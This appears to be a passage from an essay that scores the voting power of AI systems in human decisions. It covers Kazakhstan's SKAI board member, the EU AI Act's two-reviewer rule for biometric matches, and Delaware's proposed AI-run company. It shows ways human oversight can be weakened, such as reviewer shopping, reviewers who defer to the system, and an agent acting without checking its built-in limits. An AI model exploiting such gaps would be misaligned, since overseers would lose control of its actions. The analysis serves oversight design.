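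The fund's later reports describe a more modest role for SKAI. The annual report lists it as an elected member that attended six of seven meetings, but says the board uses AI to analyse data and prepare recommendations. An appendix, Samruk-Kazyna's *Information on Compliance/Non-Compliance with the Code of Corporate Governance*, mentions only an AI-based system that the board has used since September 2025. The sustainability report counts four independent directors, all human, although the fund had introduced SKAI as independent too. The listing draft describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". Zhakupov's statement is good evidence that SKAI cast votes, but if the regulator is right, those votes may have no legal effect.

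The rule for ties is unclear as well. The Government of Kazakhstan's 2021 amendments to the fund's charter, *Изменения и дополнения в Устав АО «Самрук-Қазына»*, list seven seats, none for an AI system, and set no general voting threshold or rule for ties. They require a majority of all members to elect the chair from among the independent directors, but that provision looks out of date, since the prime minister now chairs the board. We'll assume that ordinary decisions also need a majority of all members, and score the board both with and without a casting vote for the chair.

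### What SKAI's vote can change

The seven humans can vote in 128 ways. The table shows when a proposal passes under three readings of the rules.

| Humans in favour | Combinations | SKAI only advises | SKAI votes, ties fail | SKAI votes, chair breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 29 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Three, including the chair | 15 | Fails | Fails | Passes if SKAI agrees |
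| Three, without the chair | 20 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Four, including the chair | 20 | Passes | Passes if SKAI agrees | Passes |
| Four, without the chair | 15 | Passes | Passes if SKAI agrees | Passes if SKAI agrees |
| Five or more | 29 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If ties fail, SKAI's vote can only make it harder to pass a proposal. When exactly four humans are in favour, a no from SKAI defeats a proposal that the humans would have passed on their own. But a yes from SKAI can't pass a proposal that most of the humans oppose.

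A casting vote for the chair, who is the prime minister, changes this. SKAI's vote then matters only when the humans split four to three and the chair is among the three. If SKAI sides with the chair, the vote is tied and the chair's casting vote defeats the majority of the human directors. If SKAI sides with the majority, the chair loses.

The next table gives the Shapley–Shubik index followed by the Banzhaf measure, and adds two readings. In one, SKAI has no vote but still counts as a member, so five of the seven humans must agree. In the other, the board has only six humans and SKAI, as it did at SKAI's first meeting.

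| Reading | SKAI | Chair | Each other human |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKAI votes, five of eight needed, ties fail | 1/8; 35/128 | 1/8; 35/128 | 1/8; 35/128 |
| SKAI votes, chair breaks ties | 3/28; 30/128 | 1/4; 70/128 | 3/28; 30/128 |
| SKAI only advises, four of seven humans needed | 0; 0 | 1/7; 20/64 | 1/7; 20/64 |
| SKAI only advises, five of seven humans needed | 0; 0 | 1/7; 15/64 | 1/7; 15/64 |
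| Six humans and SKAI vote, four of seven needed | 1/7; 20/64 | 1/7; 20/64 | 1/7; 20/64 |

When ties fail on the full board, a member has a swing if exactly four of the other seven are in favour, which can happen in 35 ways. A chair with a casting vote has a swing if three or four of the others are in favour, which can happen in 70 ways. This is the same as if the chair had two votes out of nine.

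If SKAI votes and ties fail, each human's Banzhaf measure falls from 20/64 (0.31) to 35/128 (0.27). If SKAI fills a seat without voting, the measure falls further, to 15/64 (0.23), because a silent member raises the threshold from four votes to five and can never help anyone reach it. As before, the Shapley–Shubik index doesn't show this loss of influence.

Under each of these readings, the human directors can pass or stop anything if they all vote together, and SKAI can do neither alone. Treated as a single bloc, the humans would score 1 and SKAI 0, so SKAI has power only when the humans disagree.

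If a vacancy leaves six humans on the board, SKAI decides the result whenever they split three to three, so it can pass a proposal that only half of them support. If the chair would otherwise have had a casting vote, SKAI takes over the chair's power to settle these ties. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate in their discussions.

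The rule for ties would also matter if a court agreed with the regulator, ignored SKAI's votes and treated the board as having seven members. If ties fail, every proposal that passed had at least four human votes and would stand. If the chair breaks ties, a decision backed only by the chair, two other humans and SKAI would not stand, because four humans had opposed it. Decisions from the months with six humans could also be open to challenge if only three of them had voted in favour.

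### What SKAI's scores leave out

The scores treat SKAI as a separate participant, which is accurate only if no director controls its vote. If the chair could determine how SKAI votes, the two would form a bloc with a Shapley–Shubik index of 3/7 and a Banzhaf measure of 50/64 with the chair's casting vote, or 2/7 and 35/64 without it. None of the official accounts suggests that the prime minister has this control. But the government elected SKAI to the board and the fund runs the system, so an auditor would need to know who can change SKAI's instructions.

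If ties fail on the full board and each human votes by coin toss, SKAI would be decisive in 27 per cent of decisions. The real figure could be close to zero if the humans usually agree. The board considered 79 issues in 2025 and held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee voting. Calculating how often SKAI could have changed a result would require knowing how many of those issues split the humans four to three, or three to three while a seat was empty.

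SKAI may have more influence through the information it supplies. An adviser's score of zero means only that the humans can decide without its vote. At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge in a year. Samruk-Kazyna's *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, the Russian edition of the annual report, describes a plan to combine AI assistants for seven areas, including procurement, finance and risk management, into one SKAI assistant. Directors who rely on SKAI for most of their facts could vote as it recommends without noticing a disagreement.

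The board's power is also limited, because the government, as sole shareholder, approves the fund's strategy, sets its dividend policy and can dismiss directors early. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards at a 1 December meeting about the fund and gave the government and a state planning agency one month to prepare reforms. If we change the target from "the board approves a proposal" to "SKAI keeps its seat", the government scores 1, SKAI scores 0, and the human directors have no power over that outcome as board members.

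### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The approval rule in Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is much easier to turn into a simple game. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. An organisation may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems, such as passport gates, that only check whether people are who they claim to be.

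EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies have some of the most obvious uses for remote identification, so this exception could apply in many of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For biometric identification, the duties now start on 2 December 2027.

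Suppose an organisation assigns two reviewers to each match and acts whenever both confirm it. The participants are the AI system and the two reviewers, and the target is "the organisation acts on the match". As with the all-press shutdown button, only all three together can force this outcome, so each again has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3 and a Banzhaf measure of 1/4.

Either reviewer can stop the action, but even together they can't start it, because without a match they have nothing to confirm. Their combined Shapley–Shubik share of 2/3 therefore doesn't mean that they can usually get their way. Coleman's measures separate the two powers, giving each reviewer a power of 1 to prevent the action and only 1/7 to initiate it. This suits the rule's purpose, which is to keep people from suffering the consequences of a false match.

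The reviewers have much more power if we choose a broader target. Police officers who recognise a suspect themselves may have lawful grounds to stop that person without any match. For the target "the police stop this person", the officers could then make the stop without the AI system, and the system would score 0. Article 14(5) restricts only what an organisation does on the basis of the system's identification.

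We could also leave the system off the list of participants, like the thermostat with a fixed setting, because a matching program with fixed settings doesn't choose what to report. Each reviewer then scores 1/2 when the system reports a match and 0 when it doesn't, because the organisation can't act on a match without a report. Suppose ten wanted people walk past a camera and the system recognises seven. The reviewers can prevent action against any of the seven, but they can't use the system to find the other three. Whoever sets the system's sensitivity therefore decides which cases the reviewers see.

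### The difference between two reviewers and any two reviewers

The law requires confirmation by "at least two" people but has no rule that one reviewer's refusal is final. An organisation with a large staff might therefore send a match to other reviewers until two of them confirm it. The table compares this arrangement with one where the reviewers are fixed, and again gives the Shapley–Shubik index before the Banzhaf measure.

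| Who must confirm the match | AI system | Each reviewer | Can one reviewer stop the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assigned reviewer, where an exception applies | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2; 1/2 | Yes |
| Both of two assigned reviewers | 1/3; 1/4 | 1/3; 1/4 | Yes |
| Any two of three reviewers | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/6; 1/4 | No |
| Any two of ten reviewers | 9/11; 0.989 | 1/55; 0.009 | No |

With ten reviewers, the action can go ahead even if eight of them refuse. In a random joining order, the AI system is pivotal when at least two reviewers join before it, which happens in nine of its eleven possible positions. Adding human reviewers increases the system's share of power because it becomes easier to find two who will agree with it. An organisation can avoid this by assigning two reviewers before either sees the match and treating a refusal by either one as final.

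Two assigned reviewers offer much less protection if they don't judge separately. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. Both will confirm only 4 per cent of false matches if they judge independently, but 20 per cent if the second always copies the first, even though each still has a veto. Their errors could also coincide because both defer to the system.

The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system, and allows both to work for the same organisation. It also suggests that automatic logs of their separate checks may be enough. Logs can show whether the second reviewer answered before seeing the first reviewer's decision, but testing whether either reviewer can recognise a mistake would require planting false matches.

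### Whether an AI system can legally vote on a board

Company law generally doesn't let an AI system serve as a director with a binding vote. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be a natural person. In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li proposed that AI agents could serve as independent directors. Heminway (2026), reviewing Li's article in *Bots as Corporate Directors*, notes that Li acknowledges legislatures would first have to drop such requirements. Li also wants the law to define AI directors' voting rights and guarantee a certain number of human directors. Heminway isn't persuaded that boards should appoint AI directors now.

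An AI system can have a board seat, and even a vote, without that vote being legally binding. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given an AI system both a seat and a vote, though he called this "very uncommon". If the law doesn't recognise the system's vote, human directors can agree to follow it but can stop at any time, so the system scores 0 in a table of legal powers.

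Under Li's proposal, AI directors would always be a minority on the board. The humans would then win whenever they all agreed, but they wouldn't necessarily hold most of the power. Suppose a board has five humans and four AI directors that always vote alike, and a proposal needs five votes. The AI bloc needs only one human, while the humans can win without it only if all five agree. In a random joining order, the bloc is pivotal unless it joins first or last, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3 and each human's is 1/15. A law that allowed AI directors would therefore need to do more than keep them in the minority, such as also requiring a majority of the human directors to approve each decision. The humans could then block anything that most of them opposed.

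Delaware is considering a more radical change. In June 2026 the state announced a bill to create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", which would need no directors, executives or employees. The law firm Fasken describes the plan in *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026). A human or another company would provide the capital as the AI company's "member", roughly equivalent to an owner, and an AI agent would run the business as its manager. The agent could make contracts, buy property and go to court in the company's name. The bill is on hold until the state legislature returns in January 2027.

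The bill would start with a 30-month trial, in which most companies could take part for up to 24 months. A committee of state officials would decide which companies to admit. Each company would need a minimum amount of capital and would have to tell prospective business partners that they are dealing with an autonomous entity. The member would have limited liability, except in cases such as fraud or a failure to keep the company adequately funded.

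The scores depend on whether the target is setting up such a company or running it. If the member and the committee must both agree before the company can join the trial, each scores 1/2 and the AI agent scores 0. Once the company is operating, the agent can sign a routine contract without anyone's consent, so it scores 1 for that target and the member scores 0. Averaging the scores across the two targets would hide that the humans lose control of routine decisions once they have approved the company.

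The bill would also require developers to build limits on permitted activities into the agent, which would have to check each planned activity against them. If the agent can act without completing that check, the limits reduce its legal powers but not what it can do. A payment system outside the agent's control could enforce some of the limits by refusing any transaction that the company isn't allowed to make.
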